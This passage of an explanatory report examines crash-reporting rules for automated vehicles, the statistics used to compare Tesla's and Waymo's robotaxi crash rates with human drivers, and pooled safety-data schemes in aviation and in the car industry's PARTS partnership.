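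The narratives were largely favourable to Tesla, since other road users had run into its cars in about half of the crashes, but Tesla also wrote them. NHTSA compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints, though it does not verify each one. In one crash, the Tesla was creeping forward at 2 miles per hour at a yield sign when a car hit it from behind. It is unclear from the narrative whether the Tesla's stopping and creeping misled the driver behind, and an investigator would want the video. Because the narrative was published, outsiders can at least see that there is a question to investigate.

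### The 2026 consultation

NHTSA needs approval from the White House budget office to keep collecting the reports. In March 2026 it invited comments on its request for a three-year extension. It received 14 comments, four of them from one person. Most supported an extension but asked for changes.

Consumer Reports objected to both the notice rule and the secrecy of crash narratives. It accepted that some technical details are trade secrets, but argued that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential".

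State motor vehicle agencies were more worried about the damage threshold. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argues that a car that fails to avoid someone else's mistake may have a fault in its perception or its responses, and that a series of low-speed collisions that cause little damage could reveal the fault before a serious crash occurs. The argument is good, but AAMVA overstates the gap. It reads the rule as covering a crash only if damage exceeds $1,000 and the automated car was the striking vehicle or the only one involved, when either condition is enough. It also asks for a field on whether the car was within its operating domain. The form already has one, but the public often cannot see the answer because companies may withhold it.

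The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, objected to continuing the order in its current form. It asked NHTSA to drop driver-assistance systems from the order, exclude minor property damage, and count a system as engaged only if it was on within five seconds of the crash. It also said that a small bump can easily cause more than $1,000 of damage to a car covered in sensors. If so, the $1,000 threshold excludes fewer crashes than the state agencies fear.

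The Alliance also disputes NHTSA's estimate of 19,208 hours, because companies have to examine every crash they hear about to decide whether to report it. Ford's experience supports this. Only about 8–14% of the incidents it screens are even potentially reportable, so its staff examine seven to twelve incidents to find each one. However, NHTSA's estimate works out at only about $22,000 a year for the average company. Five times that would still be a modest sum for a car manufacturer, though perhaps not for a start-up with a few test vehicles.

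The industry's case for dropping driver assistance from crash reporting is weaker. The Alliance says that NHTSA would still have customer complaints and the older "early warning" reports that manufacturers file. But those reports arrive quarterly, cover a death only if someone has made a claim or alleged a defect, and do not identify which cars have automation. NHTSA replied that reports on driver assistance had informed numerous investigations.

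NHTSA answered the comments in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May, and changed nothing. It kept the 30-second window because control may be passing between car and driver just before a crash, and the driver may be confused about which of them is driving. It refused to require reports of near misses, which the National Academies committee had wanted regulators to collect, because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to collect total mileage, saying that the order is an early-warning system and "not currently a program designed to support" like-for-like comparisons. Investigators can ask a company for its mileage later, but the public files contain only the number of crashes, not the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

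### Reporting duties elsewhere

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies that test automated cars on the state's roads to report, within ten days, any collision that causes injury or property damage. Its rule has had no $1,000 threshold, so it can cover minor crashes that the federal order now leaves out. The state has also collected annual counts of disengagements, in which the automated system hands control to a person or a person takes it. NHTSA says it aims to replace the differing state requirements with a consistent federal one.

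Several international reporting duties are already in force. UN Regulation 157, the source of the lane-keeping tests described earlier, requires manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance. It requires manufacturers to notify the authority "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence they become aware of, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The Alliance took its five-second proposal from this rule, even though it also asked for American reporting on driver assistance to end. Because the UN rule covers only occurrences that manufacturers become aware of, it has the same weakness as the American notice rule.

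Since 2022, a European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles has required manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences in service to authorities. The EU also requires new cars to carry recorders that store the state of their safety systems before a crash, as the NTSB noted when it criticised the lack of an American equivalent. There is no public European file of individual crashes like NHTSA's.

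The UN rules on fully autonomous driving adopted in June 2026 also provide for monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service. NHTSA sought comments on a draft global version in early 2026 to help decide the American position. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for companies to supply safety information and for independent inspectors to investigate incidents. The government planned to have the whole system operating in the second half of 2027, so Britain does not yet have a national record comparable to the American one.

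### American proposals for a permanent system

The Standing General Order lapses in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the current version, unless the agency renews or replaces it. As of May 2026, NHTSA planned to make it a permanent regulation but had not published a proposal. The Alliance also wants a regulation, provided that it creates a single federal repository and bars states and cities from requiring separate reports. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would create a national repository of safety data on automated vehicles.

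A repository would make crash reports easier to find, but its value for testing would depend on what companies had to submit. The current order requires companies to submit a completed form, but not the sensor recordings a competitor would need to recreate the crash in a simulator. Companies that want to share recordings have to arrange it among themselves.

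## Turning crash reports into a comparison with human drivers

In autumn 2025, NHTSA's files listed 1,267 crashes involving Waymo's cars and four involving Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. Waymo's cars had covered more than 125 million miles without a driver, while Tesla's had covered 250,000 with a safety monitor on board. Electrek calculated that Waymo had one crash every 98,600 miles and Tesla one every 62,500, so Waymo had the lower crash rate despite having far more crashes.

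Dividing incidents by miles driven can also reverse a trend. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tracks self-driving incidents in a public database of AI failures. The monthly number of incidents rises slightly over the years, while the number per million miles falls. Both trends are too weak to distinguish from chance. The rate is also unreliable because the mileage covers only California, while the incidents include some from elsewhere.

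NHTSA's files leave out mileage, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Other operators publish little or nothing, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. For example, Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver rear-ended a driverless Waymo and two in which the Waymo rear-ended the vehicle ahead. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one vehicle in each role. Waymo's ratio could reflect safer driving, but it could also arise if its cars braked so abruptly that other drivers kept hitting them. Mileage helps to separate the two explanations. Per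 mile, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit one another, though the margin of error just includes no difference.

### Fourteen crashes in Austin

By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes of its Austin robotaxis, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's figures for paid trips implied roughly 800,000 miles. That gives about 17.5 crashes per million miles. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because paid miles exclude driving between passengers.

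Fourteen is a small number, so chance could have shifted it a good deal. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, and μ is the number to expect over the distance driven, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* crashes:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is 7.65, the μ at which 14 or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 23.5, the μ at which 14 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 0.8 million miles gives 9.6 to 29.4 crashes per million miles. The four crashes in Tesla's first 250,000 miles gave a similar rate, 16 per million, but a wider interval, from 4.4 to 41.

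EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) compares the 14 crashes with three human benchmarks. The table adds two benchmarks based on national figures for crashed vehicles.

| Human benchmark | Human rate per million miles | Tesla's rate as a multiple (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 2.0 | 8.8 (4.8–14.7) |
| Police-reported crashed vehicles | 3.3 | 5.3 (2.9–8.9) |
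| Tesla's own figure for minor collisions, one per 229,000 miles | 4.4 | 4.0 (2.2–6.7) |
| One crash per 200,000 miles, including unreported ones | 5.0 | 3.5 (1.9–5.9) |
| Crashed vehicles, doubled to allow for unreported crashes | 6.6 | 2.7 (1.5–4.5) |

The first benchmark counts crashes when it should count crashed vehicles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, as Waymo explains in its account of its methods. A company's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Comparing it with the 1.9 figure makes any robotaxi fleet look almost twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as it is. The benchmark of one crash per 200,000 miles appears to have the same fault.

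Tesla's rate is above the human one in every row, but the 14 crashes include bumps at 1 or 2 miles per hour that few people would report. Injuries make a fairer comparison. Two injury crashes in 800,000 miles is 2.5 per million miles, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.0. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, 3.25, falls within that interval, so the injury rate does not show whether Tesla's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Neither of Tesla's rates describes the software alone, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the safety monitors prevented.

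The count has since grown to 43 reports, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mile per hour, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* gives Tesla's figure of 3.1 million miles driven with no employee on board between 22 January and 18 October 2026. Dividing the reports by the miles would give a false crash rate, because the reports include crashes with monitors on board but the mileage excludes that driving.

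Tesla prefers to publish counts of zero incidents. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported that Tesla's head of AI cited that figure in July 2026. An average human driver would cover 380,000 miles without a police-reported crash more than a quarter of the time. The October figures are stronger evidence. Tesla's robotaxis had no crashes with an inflated air bag in 3.1 million miles, and Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 4.1. If that estimate is right, average drivers would have no such crashes over that distance only about 2% of the time. They would also be expected to hit only 0.52 pedestrians or cyclists, so Tesla's zero in that category means very little.

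Tesla also reports no injuries, against an expected 9.1 injury crashes, but it counts only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone went to hospital. The comparison is fair only if the expected figure was also calculated without human drivers' crashes of that kind.

### Building a fair benchmark

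Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven little. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so the researchers weight each part of a county by how much Waymo drives there.

The main comparison includes only crashes that injured someone or set off an air bag, because people often do not report dents. But about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police either. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the injury benchmark by 47%. With the correction, Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The correction is a national average and may be wrong for a particular city, but Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes without it.

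Matching the time of day is harder, because public figures for human mileage are annual averages and driving late at night is riskier than driving by day. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may simply drive more at night, in which case the comparison makes human drivers look too safe, or they may perform relatively worse in the dark. Distinguishing between these explanations requires mileage data by hour of day.

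The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is appropriate for estimating how robotaxis affect a city's crash rate, but it sets a lower standard than the attentive driver in Waymo's simulations. There are no reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, so their crash rate is hard to calculate.

These choices lead to very different estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco. Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS estimate by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27, or about 1.9 after correcting for unreported injuries. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's gives most weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, is still lower than both, by 90% against its preferred benchmark and about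 64% against the corrected IIHS one.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo employees have written most of the studies of Waymo's safety. Their 2024 journal article covered 7.1 million miles. The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Of these, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks. Waymo applies the same methods to newer data on its website. Anyone can check the crashes listed there against NHTSA's files, but the mileage is Waymo's own figure.

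*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, using insurance claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

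The IIHS study is a preprint whose three authors IIHS funded itself, though they too had to use Waymo's mileage.

| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2024 article | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| | | Any reported injury | 80% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Claims for property damage | 88% |
| | | Claims for bodily injury | 92% |
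| IIHS, 2026 | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% (60–75%) |
| | | Injury crashes | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 82% (79–85%) |
| | | Air bag inflated in any vehicle | 82% (77–85%) |
| | | Serious injury or death | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals for the newest data treat the human benchmark as exact and allow only for chance in Waymo's own crashes. Three Waymo crashes caused serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, and 183 caused any reported injury, compared with about 1,024 expected. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Careful drivers can avoid hitting the car ahead more easily than they can avoid being hit from behind.

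Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. In the IIHS sample, 31 of 64 crashed Waymos had nobody inside, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. But a Waymo's air bags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with inflated air bags fell as much as injury crashes.

### The insurance institute's method

Waymo adds estimated unreported crashes to the human record. Teoh and colleagues instead removed robotaxi crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported. They took 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real collision, and two that had no usable narrative.

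For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they read the narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes, including 64 of Waymo's 372 in driverless operation.

Without this step, Waymo's cars would have had 7.4 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 police-reported ones for human drivers, and would look 83% worse instead of 68% better. Waymo would match the human rate only if 139 of the 308 excluded crashes had been excluded wrongly. Every "maybe" was also counted against Waymo, so an error large enough to reverse the result is implausible.

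The results for single cities are weaker. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human one in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, and allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, too few to tell whether its true rate is far below or far above the human one.

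IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and criticises the federal crash data. Reading every crash narrative will become impractical as fleets grow, and companies can redact the narratives. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for the other companies, including Cruise, whose cars had 41 reportable driverless crashes. They want NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, a record of who or what was driving just before impact, and the injury scale that police use.

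Insurers need to know what crashes cost as well as how often they happen, because a car that crashes a third as often costs just as much to insure if each crash costs three times as much. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reported earlier in July that NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, still wanted credible claims data. Its members need the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before they can price automated miles differently. The Swiss Re study provides some of this data, but it covers other people's claims against Waymo and leaves out damage to the robotaxis.

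### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would also cover 50 million miles without a fatal crash about a third of the time.

At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths, but it reports three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, not counting any crash whose police report it could not obtain. If one of the three was fatal, average human drivers would do at least as well only about 2% of the time. If all three were, the figure would be about 15%. One or two crashes therefore determine whether the difference is statistically significant, and the human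 rate is also uncertain because Waymo has since expanded and changed its mix of cities. The record is encouraging, but Waymo is right not to claim a result on fatal crashes.

The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. Speeding, alcohol and unbelted passengers contribute to many road deaths, and Waymo designs its service to prevent all three. But the ratio of deaths to serious injuries may differ for a machine, because it makes different mistakes from human drivers. This is a particular concern on freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds, and the comparison excludes freeway driving.

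### Starting from test results

With Bayesian statistics, a company can combine its test results with its first miles on the road. Suppose that tests, weighted by how often each scenario occurs, suggest a rate of *a* crashes in *b* million miles. The gamma distribution turns this into a starting belief about the true rate λ, with an average of a/b:

starting belief ∝ λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

If the cars then have *k* crashes in *m* million miles, the Poisson formula makes the probability of that result proportional to λ^k × e^(−mλ). Multiplying the two gives:

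updated belief ∝ λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+m)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with an average of (a + k)/(b + m). The company adds the *k* real crashes to the *a* imagined ones, and the *m* million real miles to the *b* million imagined ones. The ratio a/b is the crash rate predicted from the tests, and *b* is how many million real miles the company thinks the tests are worth.

In a hypothetical case, tests predict that autonomous cars will have one injury crash per million miles, while human drivers have two. The cars then have 12 injury crashes in their first 4 million miles.

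| Starting point | Imagined evidence | Updated rate per million miles (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Road data alone | None | 3.0 (1.6–5.2) |
| Cautious | 2 crashes in 2 million miles | 2.3 (1.3–3.7) |
| Overconfident | 50 crashes in 50 million miles | 1.1 (0.9–1.5) |

The overconfident company concludes that its cars are clearly safer than human drivers, although they have crashed three times as often as the tests predicted. If the true rate is three injury crashes per million miles, the company's estimate will not rise above the human rate until its cars have driven 50 million miles and had about 150 such crashes. The cautious company's estimate will rise above the human rate after 2 million miles and about six crashes.

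Actuaries face the same choice when they set premiums, and they call the weight they give to real experience "credibility". Here that weight is m/(b + m), which is 67% for the cautious company and 7% for the overconfident one.

A company can catch this problem with a simple check before it updates its belief, by calculating how likely the observed crashes would be if that belief were correct. Under the overconfident belief, 12 or more crashes in 4 million miles would happen in about one in 650 launches. A company that sees such a result should question its testbed instead of averaging the crashes with its earlier estimate.

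The amount of imagined evidence should depend on how well the testbed predicted the crash rates of earlier releases. If the road rate usually turned out between about half and double the prediction, the tests count as roughly eight crashes, or 8 million miles if the rate is one crash per million miles. Running a billion more miles in the same simulator does not raise that number, because the extra runs repeat the simulator's errors. A company with only a few releases on the road has little evidence for judging its testbed, unless it can also see how other companies' predictions turned out.

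## How competitors pool safety data through a third party

Imagine five robotaxi companies whose cars share a fault that causes a dangerous failure once in 50 million miles. Each company drives 20 million miles. By the Poisson formula, the chance that any one company has at least one such failure is:

1 − e^(−20/50) ≈ 33%

For the five fleets together, the chance is:

1 − e^(−100/50) ≈ 86%

Sharing data changes which companies learn of the failure, not how likely it is to happen. If the companies pool their records, all five can learn of the fault once it happens to one of them, whereas there is only a 0.4% chance that all five discover it from their own driving alone.

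Pooling helps even more when a single failure is not enough to reveal a pattern. Engineers may attribute one odd event to chance and investigate only after a second. One company has a 6% chance of recording two or more failures, while the pool has a 59% chance.

These figures assume that all the cars are equally prone to the fault. If the other four fleets are only a quarter as prone to it as the first, the chance that it appears at least once in the pooled data falls to 55%. If only one company's software has the fault, the chance is 33% with or without pooling. Differences between cars matter less for counts of dangerous situations. How often children run out from behind parked vans does not depend on who built the approaching car, so companies operating on similar streets can pool those counts even if their cars fail in different ways.

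Competitors seldom want to give such records to one another. They can instead send the records to a trusted third party, an independent body that analyses all the competitors' data and returns only pooled or anonymised results.

### What companies owe other road users

A company that tests cars on public roads exposes people to risk without asking them. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mutual Benefit* that the company should share data with those people in return. The paper applies three principles from the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethics for research on human beings.

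Respect for persons normally requires informed consent, which a company testing on public roads cannot get from every pedestrian. Emergency medicine researchers cannot get it from unconscious patients either, so American rules require them to consult the community beforehand and publish the results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues think public authorities can approve road tests on residents' behalf, provided companies tell them enough to judge the risk.

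Beneficence means keeping harm to a minimum. A dangerous junction threatens every company's cars, and if one company doesn't share what it knows, its rivals have to discover the danger themselves, which exposes more people to it. Justice requires a fair division of burdens and benefits, but companies that test on public roads keep what they learn while the public bears the risk. Everyone may eventually benefit from safer roads, and sharing data would bring some of that benefit sooner.

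Goedicke and colleagues therefore want data sharing to be compulsory, with the most detail on crashes, near-crashes and disengagements. They point to the Food and Drug Administration, which publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, so competitors can read them.

Their argument is strongest for a new and unproven car, because once a company's cars injure fewer people than the drivers they replace, residents already get something in return for the risk. The argument also supports sharing data beyond competitors. If a company owes data to the people on the streets where its cars drive, sending it to a confidential pool does not meet that obligation, because those people cannot see the data. They do still benefit if the pool makes the cars safer.

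### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting system the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the running of it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

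1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic or dispatcher sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
2. Analysts with long experience in aviation read the account and look for hazards that need urgent attention. They may phone the reporter for details.
3. NASA sends back the slip that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. It also removes details from the account that could identify the people involved.
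4. If the hazard is still there, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can remove it, such as an airport or an aircraft manufacturer. It cannot order them to act.
5. NASA adds anonymous reports to a public database and retells instructive ones in a monthly newsletter.

The stamped slip gives people a selfish reason to report. Someone who broke a rule by accident can use it to avoid a fine or suspension, as long as they reported within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or incompetence, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities.

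NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports, but they can't be used to measure how often incidents happen, because people choose whether to report. People have the most reason to report when they have broken a rule and expect the FAA to notice. An autonomous car also has no pilot to file a report. The nearest equivalents are safety drivers, remote operators and engineers.

### Pooled flight data and aviation's safety record

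Since 2007, American airlines have pooled crew reports and aircraft recorder data through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The recorder data do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Both kinds of data go to MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE analyses the airlines' data together, looking for problems that one airline might take for isolated events, such as repeated ground-proximity warnings near the same airport. An airline can compare itself with the rest of the industry without seeing any rival's figures.

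NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, a web page about a similar scheme for cars, calls ASIAS a successful model but doesn't estimate how many accidents it has prevented. Such an estimate would be hard to make. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of American airlines, manufacturers and officials, calculated that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But ASIAS began only near the end of that period, and NASA's system had already been running for more than 20 years by 1998. Airlines were also introducing better ground-proximity warnings, more reliable engines and better crew training. Shared reports probably prompted some of those improvements, which makes the effects even harder to separate.

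Shared data improves safety only if someone acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 85 occasions on which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near that airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA already had the data, but helicopters kept using the route until the collision.

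Shared data have probably made flying safer, but nobody has measured by how much. That is a reasonable basis for trying the same approach with cars, but not for expecting an 83% fall in deaths.

### A partnership of carmakers and their regulator

In 2017, NHTSA, MITRE and a group of carmakers began exploring how to adapt ASIAS, and in 2018 they formed the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, or PARTS. Thirteen manufacturers, including Toyota, General Motors, Ford, Volkswagen and Tesla, have contributed data. Together, the thirteen account for about 90% of new vehicle sales in the United States.

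Each member of PARTS has one vote, including NHTSA, even though it regulates the others. PARTS makes decisions by consensus, so nothing goes ahead unless every member agrees. The Department of Transportation pays the full cost, while manufacturers contribute data and staff time. MITRE convenes the members, stores their data and does the analysis.

*Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS)* (Kolly and Czapp, 2019), written on behalf of NHTSA and Fiat Chrysler, sets out the partnership's founding principles. Members can leave at any time, and nobody may use the data or results to punish a member. Legally binding agreements now govern what MITRE may do with the data.

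Every member receives pooled figures, datasets and interactive charts, according to MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. Each manufacturer also receives a private comparison of its own cars with the pool. NHTSA sees only the pooled results.

Aukema, Berman and colleagues explain in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that MITRE releases a result only if it covers at least three manufacturers. If it covered only two, each could subtract its own numbers from the total to get the other's. Minivans just meet this minimum, with one model each from Honda, Chrysler and Toyota.

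These rules make it fairly safe for a manufacturer to join, but they limit what the public can learn. The published results never show whose brakes work best, and any manufacturer can veto a study that might embarrass it. NHTSA also gives up using the pool to investigate a defect in one company's cars, and has to do that by other means.

### Matching cars to police reports

The largest published studies use equipment records for 98 million vehicles and police reports of 21.2 million crashes. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) describes how MITRE puts them together:

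1. Nine manufacturers send a record of each vehicle they sold in the United States. It contains the 17-character identification number, the driver-assistance features fitted at the factory, the dates of manufacture and sale, and whether the buyer was a private customer or a fleet.
2. NHTSA supplies every police-reported crash from 15 states, and the University of Michigan adds those from Michigan.
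3. MITRE translates the manufacturers' names for features into common definitions. It does the same for the states' descriptions of damage, using a clock face on which 12 is the front of the car and 6 is the back.
4. MITRE then matches the identification numbers in the two sets of records. The crashes involved 36.8 million vehicles, of which 7.7 million matched a manufacturer's record and 2.1 million had crashed in a way that was relevant to the features under study.

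For these studies, the manufacturers supply lists of equipment, not failures. NHTSA already had most of the crash reports, but the reports did not reliably show which cars had automatic braking. PARTS therefore shows that competitors will pool data that are useful and only moderately sensitive. It is weaker evidence that they would pool data on their worst incidents, although according to Kolly and Czapp, members supplied four million warranty records in the first phase.

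### Estimating a benefit without knowing the mileage

Analysts would normally test whether automatic braking prevents crashes by comparing crashes per mile for cars with and without it. PARTS at first had no mileage data, so it used a substitute called quasi-induced exposure. Automatic braking should stop a car from hitting the vehicle ahead but should have little effect on how often other drivers hit that car from behind, so the number of times cars are hit from behind indicates how much they are driven in traffic.

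| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Without automatic braking | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

The estimated benefit is one minus the ratio of the two ratios:

1 − 0.316/0.756 ≈ 58%

This raw figure overstates the benefit of automatic braking, because cars that have it are usually newer and differ in other ways too. PARTS adjusts for the driver's age and sex, the weather, the speed limit, the model year and several other factors, which reduces the estimate to 49%. The adjustment is least certain for cars from 2020 onwards, because nearly all of them have automatic braking and there are few similar cars without it to compare them with. PARTS assumes that the trend from earlier model years continued, and the estimate will be wrong to the extent that it did not.

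PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checked the substitute against real mileage. Manufacturers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, taken from dealer visits or sent by the vehicles. Each manufacturer chose one small SUV and one pickup truck. In the states with crash data, vehicles with automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 6,104 times in 66.8 billion miles, compared with 5,213 times in 23.7 billion miles for vehicles without it.

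After adjustment, the mileage method gave a reduction of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 53%. Quasi-induced exposure gave 48% for the same vehicles. This agreement supports using quasi-induced exposure in place of mileage, but it does not confirm every other part of the analysis. Both estimates use the same crashes and adjustments, and neither accounts for who was driving, so that omission could bias both equally.

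The mileage data also made it possible to test the assumption about being hit from behind. Vehicles with automatic braking were hit from behind about 6% less often per mile, though the true difference could be zero. If the difference is really 6%, the method slightly understates the benefit, and the main estimate should be about 52% instead of 49%.

### Results from the pool

The main study covers crashes of any severity. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) repeats the analysis for crashes that hurt someone.

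| Feature | Type of crash | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | All front-to-rear crashes | 49% (48–50%) |
| | With a moderate or worse injury | 55% (54–57%) |
| | With a serious or fatal injury | 42% (36–47%) |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Frontal crashes that injured a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 9% (3–14%) |
| Lane departure warning only | One car leaving the road | 2% (−1 to 5%) |
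| Warning and lane keeping | One car leaving the road | 5% (3–8%) |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | One car leaving the road | 4% (1–8%) |

Finding the 49% reduction did not really require such a large pool. Aukema and colleagues found the same reduction with 47 million vehicles and noted that it was consistent with earlier research, some of which used one manufacturer's cars.

The pedestrian result is a better argument for pooling. With 47 million vehicles, Aukema and colleagues could not detect an effect. The larger study found a small benefit, though the interval comes fairly close to zero. If the nine manufacturers had equal shares of the data, one working alone would have an interval about three times as wide, from roughly 24% fewer crashes to 9% more, and could not tell whether its system worked.

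Automatic braking also seems to be improving. It reduced all front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023, a statistically significant difference. For moderate or worse injuries, the estimated reduction rose from 49.1% to 58.5%. MITRE's announcement quoted a PARTS co-chair from Toyota on the "nearly 60%" reduction in newer cars, a fair rounding of 58.5%. But the increase between the older and newer cars was not statistically significant after PARTS corrected for multiple comparisons, so it is weaker evidence of progress than the trend in all crashes.

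The benefit of braking is smaller for serious and fatal injuries, perhaps because more of these crashes happen at speeds from which the car cannot stop in time. The police reports give the speed limit but not the car's speed, so they cannot be used to test this explanation.

The pooled data also allowed a rare comparison between test-track results and real crashes. In one of NHTSA's tests, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour approaches another moving at 20 and has to brake without help from the driver. PARTS found that car models that failed this test also prevented a smaller share of real crashes, which is good evidence that the test measures something useful. The comparison is incomplete, however, because models with no test result on file did better than average, and PARTS does not know why those results are missing.

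### Conditions in which the features may fall short

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looks for conditions in which automatic braking is less effective. If automatic braking prevented the same share of crashes everywhere, the proportion of crashed cars that have it would be about the same on straight roads as on bends. A higher proportion on bends suggests that it works less well there.

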